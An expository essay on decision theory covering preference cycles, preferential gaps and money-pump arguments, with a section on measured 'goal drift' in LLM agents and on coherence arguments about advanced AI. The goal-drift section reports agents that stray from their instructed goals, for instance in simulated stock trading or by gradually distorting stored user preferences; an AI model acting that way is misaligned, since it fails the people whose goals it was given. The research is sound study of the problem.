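# Do inconsistent goals make an agent drift? Preference cycles, coherence arguments and the evidence

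## What counts as an inconsistent goal, and what counts as drift?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Decision theorists describe what an agent wants by its preferences, meaning which of two options it would rather have. They usually assume that these preferences form a ranking from worst to best, but those of real agents may not. Someone may prefer one job to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, or resolve at night to get up early and want something else at dawn. People who build AI agents meet a problem that looks similar when a program starts out with one goal and is pursuing another hundreds of steps later. Whether inconsistent goals make an agent drift depends on what "inconsistent" and "drift" mean, and each word covers several different things.

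### Preferences and the numbers that fit them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of three holiday destinations, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. The basic notion is weak preference. A traveller weakly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok if she regards Cardiff as at least as good as Bangkok. If she does not also weakly prefer Bangkok to Cardiff, she strictly prefers Cardiff. If she does, she is indifferent between them. From here on, "prefers" means "strictly prefers".

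Two conditions turn a heap of such comparisons into a ranking. One is completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The other is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. (The formal version uses weak preference, so that it covers indifference too.)

Suppose the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. We can represent her preferences by assigning 3 to Cardiff, 2 to Bangkok and 1 to Amsterdam. An assignment that gives higher numbers to preferred outcomes is called a utility function. The numbers 100, 2 and −7 would work just as well, because only their order matters. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

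Now change one comparison, so that she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. Writing *u* for the number each city gets, we would need

u(Cardiff) > u(Bangkok) > u(Amsterdam) > u(Cardiff),

and Cardiff's number would have to be larger than itself. No choice of numbers gets round this. Her preferences form a preference cycle, a loop of strict preferences. A missing comparison defeats the numbers as well, since of any two numbers one is larger or they are equal, and there is no third possibility to stand for "I can't rank these". Coherent preferences are those that a single utility function can represent.

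### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Numbers that record only the order of preferences can't guide risky choices. If Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam are scored 3, 2 and 1, a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam averages 2, the same as Bangkok. If they are scored 100, 2 and −7, the ranking is the same, but the coin toss averages 46.5, far more than Bangkok. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem with lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's value is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

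Their theorem rests on four axioms about preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

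An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function *u*. A lottery's expected utility is found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. The function *u* is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In a version of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 66% chance of $2,400, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so by Independence the preference should not flip. Many people who accept the axiom in the abstract still see nothing irrational in the flip. So breaking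 an axiom may not amount to contradicting oneself in the ordinary sense.

Under the theorem, expected utility can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy the axioms. The agent need not calculate anything. The theorem does not involve trades, money or the passage of time, so it does not show that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose anything. The relevant kind of loss is following a dominated strategy, a plan for which another available plan is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences. For example, paying $20 to end up with the contract one already had is dominated by doing nothing. Showing that an agent that breaks an axiom will follow a dominated strategy takes a further argument, with assumptions about how the agent handles a series of offers. The best-known argument of this sort is the money pump, a series of trades that returns the agent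 to its starting point with less money.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

A preference cycle is the clearest case of an inconsistent goal. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. In both cases, the drinker prefers less sugar for health reasons. But three lumps taste noticeably sweeter than one, so the drinker prefers three to one. Each preference is reasonable on its own, but together they form a cycle.

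A preferential gap is a pair of options that the agent neither ranks nor treats as equal. Suppose someone has two job offers, one near family and one abroad, and cannot say which is better. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 a year on either offer would decide it. If she still cannot say which is better after the extra $100, she has a gap. Some gaps close with more thought or information. Others may not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of choosing between destroying the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda. A gap is not a contradiction, because the agent has made no judgement about which option is better or whether they are equal. But economists commonly assume completeness, meaning that an agent has no gaps, and no utility function can represent preferences without it, so a gap is often seen as a defect. Many philosophers disagree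 because they think rationality constrains the judgements a person holds but does not require a judgement about everything. Whether gaps also expose an agent to loss is a separate dispute.

Preferences can also conflict across time. At eleven at night, a man prefers getting up at six to sleeping in, but at six he prefers sleeping in. His ranking may be complete and transitive at each moment, but he would overturn at one time the choice he would make at the other.

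Last come two objectives that cannot both be met, such as low rent and a short commute. This is the case people most readily call a contradictory goal, and it need not be incoherent at all. Say three flats are on offer:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Daily commute |
|---|---|---|
| P | $800 | 60 minutes |
| Q | $900 | 40 minutes |
| R | $1,000 | 20 minutes |

A tenant who counts each minute of daily travel as $4 of rent gets total costs of $1,040, $1,060 and $1,080 for flats P, Q and R, and so ranks them in that order. At $6 a minute the order reverses. Either rate gives every flat a single total cost, so the tenant's preferences cannot form a loop or leave two flats uncompared. The tenant still has to trade one objective against the other, and may regret it, but a fixed rate of exchange makes the preferences coherent.

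Whether the tenant keeps to that rate matters more than the conflict itself. If the tenant uses $4 a minute when two flats differ by 20 minutes, because the difference seems small, and $6 when they differ by 40, then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P ($1,120 against $1,160), which is a preference cycle. A tenant with no settled rate may have a gap instead, and one whose rate jumps on the morning of the move has a clash across time. Ranking the options on each objective, without any rate, doesn't guarantee coherence either. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for merging such rankings can meet four plausible conditions and also yield a complete and transitive result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences.

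### Three kinds of drift

Cycling is behaviour that returns to an earlier state while the preferences stay fixed. If the tenant whose preferences form a loop were offered a swap every month and considered only the current offer, they would move from P to R, from R to Q and from Q back to P, repeatedly, with no change in what they want. Gustafsson states explicitly that the agents in money-pump arguments do not revise their preferences at any point in the series of offers. Cycling also does not imply a preference cycle. A commuter leaves home every morning and the office every evening, and prefers the whole routine to staying in either place.

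In path-dependent wandering, the agent's preferences also stay fixed, but where it ends up depends on the order in which choices are offered. Suppose the woman with two job offers keeps whatever she has until something better turns up. She will take whichever job is offered first, near family or abroad, and stay in it. An observer who saw only where she ended up might wrongly conclude that she had a firm preference for that job.

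Preference change is a lasting change in what an agent prefers, and it can result from habit or from imitating other people. Whether an agent's preferences have changed can depend on which preferences we mean. A traveller who switches from Cardiff to Bangkok on hearing that it will rain all week in Cardiff has changed her ranking of cities because a belief changed, but she may like sunshine exactly as much as before. Some theorists hold that stable preferences generally underlie apparent changes of preference, though the evidence from habit and social influence makes that hard to defend in every case.

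### What "goal drift" measures in AI agents

The AI agents now in wide use are language models that act step by step, for instance by calling software tools. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift in such agents as a tendency to deviate over time from the goal set in their instructions. Their agents traded simulated stocks. The drift score is the share of its budget an agent put into stocks that suited its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share it put there in the run being scored. If those shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. The team make no claim about what goes on inside the agent.

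A score of 0.2 could therefore come from any of the three kinds of drift, or from an agent that has lost track of its instructions or cannot do the job. Arike and colleagues add up investments over the whole test, so an agent that strays and comes back keeps a positive score. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) instead score the agent's holdings at each moment, so a full recovery brings the score back to zero. Both scores sort the stocks into just two groups, so neither could reveal a preference cycle, which takes at least three options.

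Other papers use the term more broadly. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift means that a temporary subgoal crowds out the overall task, as when an agent keeps searching for information it already has. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that records a user's mild preference as slightly stronger each time it rewrites its stored notes, until it acts on something the user never wanted. To an observer, this would look much like preference change.

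These explanations make different predictions, so experiments could in principle tell them apart:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Offer every pair of options separately, before and after the run | The same loop appears both times |
| Path-dependent wandering | Make the same offers in a different order | The end point moves, but the pairwise preferences do not |
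| Preference change | Repeat the pairwise choices later, in a fresh setting | The answers differ from the first round and stay different |
| Failure of memory | Restate the goal, or correct the agent's notes | The agent returns to the goal |
| Lack of skill | Set each part of the task on its own | The agent fails even when nothing competes with the goal |

The fresh setting matters for language models. Their parameters normally stay fixed during a run, so if the departure disappears once the experimenter clears the conversation, it was not a lasting change in what the model prefers. Pairwise choices can also mislead, because an agent can learn something from the options it is offered. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a guest would rather stay for tea than go home, but leaves in a hurry when the host offers tea or cocaine. The guest's preferences need not have changed,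 since the guest learned something about the host from the offer.

There is some direct evidence on memory. Arike and colleagues replaced the early part of a run with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift fell substantially in nearly every case, which counts against the idea that the agent drifted merely because its instructions were too far back in the text. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, removed the external store that held a game-playing agent's plan, and the agent then abandoned the plan on essentially every step the test could score. The effect is striking, but it comes from two usable runs of one game, with an agent that never completed a level.

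Skill is harder to separate from motivation, because Menon and colleagues found models that identified the correct goal and still failed to sell the stocks that conflicted with it. Clearer instructions helped some models, so part of the measured drift may have been plain ambiguity. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a way to allow for limited ability. They test each subtask separately, work out how well the agent would do if it used those skills fully, and then compute

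(actual score − random score) / (full-skill score − random score).

A result of 1 means that the agent used its full ability, even if it did badly. Most of the tested models did not fully apply their skill at estimating the height of a block. They could do it reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower.

Repeating the same task also helps. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) treats tasks that an agent always fails as signs of missing ability, and tasks that it sometimes fails as signs of unreliability. But constant failure does not by itself show missing ability, since an agent that steadily pursued some other goal would also fail every time. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore also uses probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate the agent's picture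 of its surroundings and its plans from the model's internal activity. If the internal plan leads to the goal but the actions do not, the agent probably failed to carry out the plan.

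## Do cyclic preferences make an agent go in circles and lose?

A preference cycle is a pattern in what an agent would choose from each pair of options. Whether the agent goes in circles over time also depends on which offers it gets, in what order, and how it decides on them. Philosophers have worked this out in most detail while arguing about the money pump. They mainly debate whether cyclic preferences are irrational, but their examples also show when an agent with such preferences will circle, lose money, or do one without the other.

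### From betting to job offers

The idea that inconsistency costs money began with bets. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, "a cunning bettor" could offer bets on which that person would lose whatever happened. Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* gives an example, with the stakes put in dollars here. A man thinks that horses A and B each have a 1/2 chance of winning a race, but that the chance of one or the other winning is only 3/4. If each bet has a $20 prize, he will pay $10 for a bet on A and $10 for a bet on B, and he will sell a bet on "A or B" for $15. If either horse wins, he collects $20 and pays out $20, and if neither wins, no prizes are paid. Either way he loses $5, because he bought two bets for $20 in total and sold one for $15.

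Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) applied the idea to preferences in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. In their example, which Levy (2014) quotes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, a Mr. S. compares three university posts: full professor at $5,000 a year, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, presumably because each step up in rank costs him only $500. But he prefers assistant to full, where the difference is $1,000. He starts as an assistant professor, and the head of department, who knows his preferences, asks $25 for each change of post.

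| Offer | He gives up | He gets | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant | Associate | −$25 |
| 2 | Associate | Full | −$50 |
| 3 | Full | Assistant | −$75 |

After the third trade he is back in his old post and has lost $75. The head of department can then repeat the three trades, and eighty rounds would use up a year's salary.

The example depends on four assumptions:

- Mr. S. chooses myopically. He judges each offer as if it were the last he would ever get.
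- Somebody makes the offers, in an order that follows the loop. If the head of department had opened with the full professorship, Mr. S. would have turned it down.
- He will pay at every step, so each preference has to outweigh $25, even when he has already spent $50. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get it.
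- His preferences stay the same throughout, and they are preferences about posts and money, whatever the history behind them. If he hated the thought of buying back his old job, he could refuse the third offer.

The loop must also consist of strict preferences. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that transitivity can fail without such a loop. Without the health worries, the coffee drinker with the sweet tooth would be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but would still prefer three to one. A trader can't charge for a swap between things the customer values equally, so the money pump argument has to be extended to cover such cases.

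### Looking ahead

The obvious reply is that Mr. S. should notice what is going on. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick wrote that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders". Defenders of the argument can't get round this by supposing that Mr. S. doesn't know about the later offers, because losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. So suppose he knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the dealing stops as soon as he refuses one. A sophisticated agent, who foresees its own later choices, starts from the last offer and works back:

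1. At the third offer he would be a full professor, $50 down. He would rather be an assistant professor, $75 down, so he would accept.
2. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up as an assistant professor, $75 down. Refusing it leaves him an associate professor, $25 down. He prefers that, so he would refuse.
3. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up as an associate professor, $25 down. He prefers that to staying where he is, so he accepts.

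He buys one promotion and stops, having paid $25 for something he thinks is worth more. Rabinowicz shows in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a sophisticated agent facing this kind of pump stops before completing the first round, however many options the loop contains and however many rounds the trader has planned.

A plan alone does not keep an agent from going in circles. Decision theorists call an agent naive if it starts on an attractive plan without considering whether it will follow through. Mr. S. might plan to accept two offers and remain a full professor. But when the third offer comes, he prefers to be an assistant professor, so he drops the plan and completes the circle. The sophisticated agent avoids this because it predicts that it would abandon the plan.

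### Pumps that work on an agent with foresight

The sophisticated Mr. S. was safe because the offers stopped once he refused one. In 1997 Rabinowicz noticed that this protection disappears if the trader is persistent. Suppose the head of department will approach Mr. S. exactly three times, and will repeat any offer he has refused. Mr. S. will accept whatever he is offered the last time, so an earlier refusal only leaves him one step further back in the loop. If he accepts every time, he ends up as an assistant professor, $75 down, which he prefers to being a full professor, $50 down, the result of refusing once. He therefore accepts all three offers, knowing from the start what the result will be.

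The problem is that Mr. S. reasons by backward induction, so before deciding on the first offer he has to predict what he would do after refusing it. By his own reasoning, refusing would be a mistake, and after one mistake he may have less reason to trust himself to choose well. If he expects one mistake to lead to others, his prediction fails, and so does the argument for accepting the first offer.

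Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a pump that avoids this problem. They call it the Upfront Money Pump. Here it is an acceptance that ends the dealing. For Mr. S., again starting as an assistant professor, the offers would be:

1. Pay $25 and remain an assistant professor.
2. If he refuses that, become a full professor at no charge.
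3. If he refuses that too, become an associate professor at no charge.

If he accepts the first offer, he pays $25 to remain an assistant professor, though he could keep both his post and his money by refusing all three offers. He accepts because of what he would do later if he refused. At the third offer, he would take the associate professorship, which he prefers to his present post. At the second, he would therefore be choosing between full and associate professor, and he would take full. So at the first, he is choosing between being an assistant professor who has paid $25 and being a full professor who has paid nothing. He prefers the former, so he pays.

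This conclusion does not require Mr. S. to trust his own judgement after a mistake, only for as long as he has made none. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then he reaches the second offer without having made a mistake, so he can still trust himself. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. Then he can also trust himself at the third, where he would become an associate professor. But he prefers the full professorship he has just refused, so refusing the second offer was irrational after all. He would therefore accept the second offer and become a full professor. He considers that worse than paying $25 to stay put, so refusing the first offer was also irrational.

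The sum can be as large as the trader likes. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz imagine a long series of possible offers running round the loop, each costing one cent less than the one before. By the same reasoning, the agent accepts the first offer and pays $1,000,000.02 to keep what it already had. The series contains 100,000,002 possible offers, but the trader only has to make the first. This works only if the agent would still care about a one-cent difference in the same way after spending a million dollars, and few real preferences are likely to be that insensitive to wealth.

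The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on a myopic agent, who judges each offer alone. A myopic Mr. S. would refuse to pay $25 for nothing, refuse the full professorship because he prefers his present post, and then accept the associate professorship free of charge. He would end up better off by his own standards. The original pump works on the myopic agent but fails on the sophisticated one, so a trader choosing between the two pumps has to know how the agent makes decisions as well as what it prefers. A persistent trader doesn't need to know how the agent makes decisions, since both kinds of agent accept all three of his offers.

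### Dougherty's ice cream

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* avoids backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She starts with a pint of each. An ice-cream seller tells her that he will offer her three trades, whatever she decides about each: strawberry for vanilla plus a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate.

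If she is going to accept the other two trades, accepting the first leaves her with one pint of each flavor, while refusing it leaves her with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and no strawberry. Accepting therefore gets her a pint of strawberry instead of a pint of vanilla, and she thinks that is worth the fee. The same is true if she is going to refuse one or both of the other trades, so she prefers to accept the first trade whatever else she does. This reasoning applies to each trade, so she accepts all three and has paid for the ice cream she already had.

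She doesn't have to predict her later choices, but Dougherty concedes that the argument applies to fewer cases. The goods must come in separate units, and her preference between flavours can't depend on how many pints she already has. That leaves out jobs, since Mr. S. can't hold three at once. Her choices must also have no effect on one another. If refusing the first trade would lead her to refuse the rest, she should refuse it, because she would keep her ice cream and her money. Dougherty thinks this last condition is met if her preferences don't change and she acts only on them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt this, since a choice now might affect how rationally she chooses later.

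### Agents that take the past into account

Backward induction rests on a principle called decision-tree separability. A decision tree is a diagram of all the choices an agent might face, and the principle is that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. When Mr. S. considers the third offer in the original pump, it doesn't matter that he could once have kept his old post without paying, because that option is no longer available.

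Edward McClennen rejected this principle in 1990 and defended what he called resolute choice. As Rabinowicz explains the view, a resolute agent considers every outcome it could reach, picks one worth choosing, and follows the path to it. Mr. S. could decide at the outset to refuse everything, and then do so. This works only if at least one outcome is worth choosing when all of them are available. If each is unacceptable because he prefers another, he has no plan to follow. McClennen assumed that some outcome is always worth choosing.

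It is harder to explain why Mr. S. would stick to his plan when he gets an offer he prefers. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers the possible explanations and rejects them all. If Mr. S. refuses while still preferring to accept, he is acting against everything he cares about at that moment. If adopting the plan has changed his preferences, which is McClennen's own account, he avoids the money pump by giving up the preferences in question. If the plan makes him unable to accept, he had an extra option at the start, to bind himself to the plan, and a trader could make that option too expensive to be worth taking. And if he simply values keeping to his plans, Gustafsson thinks he is committing the sunk cost fallacy.

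Rabinowicz disagrees that being resolute means having one's hands tied. A resolute agent, he writes, decides afresh at each step whether to keep going, so resoluteness doesn't add an option to the problem. He doesn't think rationality demands it, though. This kind of self-control is good to have, like a good memory, but people have it in different degrees and it usually weakens over longer periods.

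Gustafsson objects to the claim that cyclic preferences are rational, but these objections don't rule out resolute choice as a description of how an agent behaves. If an agent sticks to a plan of refusing, it keeps its money, whether or not there is a good reason for it to stick to the plan.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, questions the same principle and asks about agents that remember their earlier trades. Memory would protect Mr. S. only if it affected his choices, since he could recall every payment and still prefer the next position to the one he has. Suppose he follows the rule "never pay to get back something I gave up". In the original pump, he accepts two offers and then stops, ending up as a full professor who has lost $50. The rule would not help him against the Upfront Money Pump, because there he gives nothing up.

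Such a rule could also mean that we had described his preferences wrongly. Perhaps he regards "assistant professor" and "assistant professor, having paid $75 to get back here" as different outcomes, in which case his preferences were never cyclic. Levy discusses an example by the philosopher John Broome that makes such a distinction look reasonable. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to Rome, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then seem cowardly. The cycle disappears if we treat staying at home instead of mountaineering as a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome.

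But anyone can use this move to explain away any cycle. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This lets him set aside a dislike of having been pumped, which he considers irrational, but his argument now depends on a view about what people may reasonably care about. It will not convince someone who thinks it is reasonable to mind having been pumped.

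### Is the loss the real problem?

Mr. S. loses his $75 only if he meets a trader who knows his preferences and wants to exploit them, and such traders are presumably rare. Some defenders of the argument reply that his preferences would be defective even if nobody exploited them. Levy describes a version that Gustafsson published in 2013, which involves no trades. Mr. S. has to pick one of the three posts, and whichever he picks, he would rather have another. On this view his preferences are defective because they can't settle a choice, and being open to exploitation is, in Levy's words, "indicative, not constitutive" of the defect.

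Levy agrees that the exploitation argument is incomplete, but argues that the version without trades also fails. It assumes that Mr. S.'s pairwise preferences determine what he prefers when all three posts are available. They may not, since he might see the larger choice differently, or pick at random and be content. He could choose from all three without regret and still keep all his pairwise preferences.

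The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a different objection. When Mr. S. faces the persistent trader's first offer, he can't decide then to refuse the later ones. He can only predict what he will do. So he never chooses something worse when something better is available to him. Levi concluded that Mr. S. pays a kind of tax on his preferences, and that paying a tax is not irrational. Gustafsson answers a similar objection by saying that Mr. S. can't count on his later self because his preferences are cyclic, and that the argument is directed against those preferences, not his first choice.

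Rabinowicz, who invented the persistent trader, also does not call cyclic preferences irrational, since they may have good grounds. In one of his examples, someone judges a hundred options by a hundred criteria, and each option beats the one before it on ninety-nine of them. The first option also beats the last on ninety-nine criteria, so the preferences form a cycle. A series of imperceptible differences can also produce a cycle, as in the puzzle of the self-torturer.

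He thinks that pumps show the harm in deciding things one at a time, and gives the example of a couple who jointly own a Fiat. The wife prefers a Volvo to the Fiat and the Fiat to a Saab, while the husband prefers the Saab to the Volvo. A dealer can trade the wife a Volvo for the Fiat, then trade the husband a Saab for the Volvo, then trade the wife the Fiat back for the Saab, charging a small fee each time. Neither of them has cyclic preferences, but they end up with the car they started with and have paid three fees, and someone who saw only the trades might take them for one person with cyclic preferences.

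Even a single agent with coherent preferences can lose money if it is myopic enough. Gustafsson considers an endless series of offers. Each adds a little to the agent's winnings, but anyone who accepts them all must hand everything back and pay a penalty. An agent that only wants more money and looks at one offer at a time will accept them all.

So exploitation can occur without a preference cycle. In *On Money Pumps* (2001), Cubitt and Sugden argue that a preference cycle can also occur without exploitation. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps and show that behaviour can meet the definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. An agent could be trivially invulnerable by refusing every trade, but the behaviour they describe also meets a second requirement, which they call maximal opportunism. Deriving an orderly ranking of options from these two requirements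 takes two further conditions.

Gustafsson can accept much of this. He says his argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, or that coherent ones are useful. He needs only one possible situation in which an agent with cyclic preferences, choosing rationally, ends up paying for what it could have kept. This makes his conclusion about rationality harder to refute, but also a poor guide to what a given agent will do.

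### When a cycle in preferences becomes a cycle in action

The three series of offers to Mr. S. turn out quite differently depending on how he decides. In this table, the resolute Mr. S. has adopted a plan to refuse every offer.

| Series of offers | Myopic | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pump: a refusal ends the dealing | Full circle, −$75 | Associate professor, −$25 | Stays put, $0 |
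| Persistent trader: refused offers return | Full circle, −$75 | Full circle, −$75 | Stays put, $0 |
| Upfront Money Pump | Associate professor, $0 | Stays put, −$25 | Stays put, $0 |

His preferences are the same in every cell, but he goes in a circle in only three of the nine. The most carefully defended pump causes a loss without any movement, so an observer looking for repeated changes of direction would miss it. An agent can also circle without losing, like the tenant who keeps swapping flats, if the swaps are free.

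He will trade in circles only if the offers keep coming one pair at a time, in an order that follows his cycle of preferences. He must either judge each offer alone or see that refusing won't make the offers stop. Any fee must stay below what the next trade is worth to him, which becomes less likely as his savings run down. He also must not let his earlier trades count against the next one. If any of these conditions fails, he may well stop somewhere. Where he stops can depend on which offer came last, in which case he would be wandering in a path-dependent way rather than cycling.

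These trades don't change his preferences. After the third, he still ranks associate above assistant, which is why the head of department can sell him the same promotion again. If he had come to prefer his old post for good, he would refuse the fourth offer. He may reconsider if he feels foolish or works out how much he has spent, but then his preferences change because of his reaction to the loss. An agent that lacks any such reaction can repeat the cycle many times without its preferences changing.

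## Are gaps in an agent's preferences exploitable too?

A trader can sell Mr. S. the same promotion again and again because his preferences form a cycle. An agent with a preferential gap may have no cycle, only a pair of options it can't rank. It can still end up worse off than it started, depending on how it chooses in such cases.

### Getting worse off without a loop

Take the woman who can't choose between a job near her family (A) and a job abroad (B). Suppose both pay $60,000, and a difference of $100 wouldn't settle the matter. She prefers A to the same job at $59,900 (A−), but she can't rank B against either A or A−.

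She starts with A, and a recruiter offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so her preferences give her no reason to refuse. If she accepts, the recruiter offers to swap B for A−. She doesn't prefer B to A− either, so she might accept again. She would then have her old job back at $100 a year less, although she would have refused a direct swap of A for A−. Her preferences haven't changed and contain no cycle, so this is path-dependent wandering.

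Indifference would have protected her, because she would then have refused the second swap over the $100 pay cut. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly when a test with small changes like this one reveals incomplete preferences. They conclude that the result need not be a problem for the possibility of rational choice.

How much she can lose depends on the gap. Suppose she would clearly prefer B once the job near her family paid less than $55,000. If B's pay stays the same, the recruiter can take her down to $55,000 in steps of $100, but no further. If the recruiter cuts B's pay as well, neither job may become clearly better, and she may never reach a swap that she would refuse.

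Still, she doesn't have to accept these offers. If she tosses a coin at each one, she has a 1/4 chance of ending up with A−. If she trades only for something she prefers to what she has, she keeps A.

### A pump that relies on caution

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this series of offers the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang. He accepts that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the recruiter may end up only swapping one job for the other. He also thinks the woman should refuse the first swap, because once she has B, she might go on to A−, which is worse than A, and she can't reach anything she prefers to A.

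He then designs the Precaution Money Pump, which exploits this caution. She again starts with A and knows all four offers in advance. Accepting any offer ends the dealing, and if she refuses them all, she keeps A.

| Offer | What she gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A−: near family, $59,900 |
| 2 | A−−: near family, $59,800 |
| 3 | B: abroad, $60,000 |
| 4 | B−: abroad, $59,900 |

She can't rank any of the jobs near her family against either job abroad. Working back from the last offer, she reasons as follows:

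1. At offer 4, she can't rank B− against A, so she might end up with either.
2. At offer 3, accepting gets her B. Refusing might get her B−, which is worse, or A, which she doesn't prefer to B. Caution tells her to accept.
3. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between A−− and B. She can't rank them, so she might end up with either.
4. At offer 1, accepting gets her A−. Refusing might get her A−−, which is worse, or B, which she doesn't prefer to A−. Caution tells her to accept.

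She ends up with A−, although she could have kept A by refusing everything. This time her preferences and her caution together require her to accept.

The argument needs several assumptions. One is that gaps are symmetrical, so that if a small pay cut in one option leaves the agent unable to choose, so does some small pay cut in the other. Another is that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice, unless the fault lies in the agent's beliefs or preferences. The most important is decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still available matter to a choice.

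The obvious objection is that she has nothing to fear at offer 4, because the choice will be hers. If she has just turned down $60,000 abroad, she can refuse $59,900 there. Gustafsson replies that B is no longer available by then, so letting it influence her would be the sunk cost fallacy. He recognises that his argument would fail if rationality required her to stick to a tie-breaking rule, but separability rules out such a requirement.

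He makes the same reply to resolute agents, who keep to a plan made earlier, but it is less persuasive in the woman's case. To keep to his plan, Mr. S. would have to refuse a post that he preferred to the one he had. The woman only has to choose between two jobs that she can't rank, so she can take the past into account without acting against any of her preferences.

### What the coherence theorems say

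This dispute matters to people who try to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They often cite "coherence theorems", which *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes as showing that a system must either act as a utility maximiser or waste resources. If that were true, and capable systems didn't waste resources, we could expect them to maximise expected utility. But no utility function can represent preferences with gaps, so such a theorem would have to show that any agent with gaps is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and none of the commonly cited theorems does.

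| Theorem or argument | What it shows | Why it doesn't rule out gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | Expected utility represents preferences exactly when they satisfy four axioms | Completeness is one of the axioms, and the theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
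| Bolker-Jeffrey | Another result of this kind, with different axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break certain rules will accept bets that lose for certain | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
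| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Of the theorems cited in coherence arguments, the complete class theorem comes closest to showing that gaps are exploitable, since it concerns dominated strategies. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete. Gustafsson's money-pump argument for completeness depends on principles that people can reasonably reject, such as separability. His money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so an agent with gaps can resist those too.

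An agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the woman refuses A−. In the Precaution Money Pump, she refuses the first offer. This refusal rules out A−−, and if she later refuses B, that rules out B− too. She ends up with A or B, neither of which is worse than what she started with.

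The rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because it is worse than X. She can't prefer Y to Z, because then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, and she would have foreseen that everything ahead was worse than X and taken X.

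An agent needs foresight more if her strict preferences aren't transitive. Suppose she prefers X to Y and Y to Z but can't rank X against Z. Offered X or Z, she might pick Z, then pay a cent to swap it for Y and another cent to swap Y for X. She would end up with X but two cents poorer than if she had chosen it at the start. If she knows about the later offers, she will see this and take X at once.

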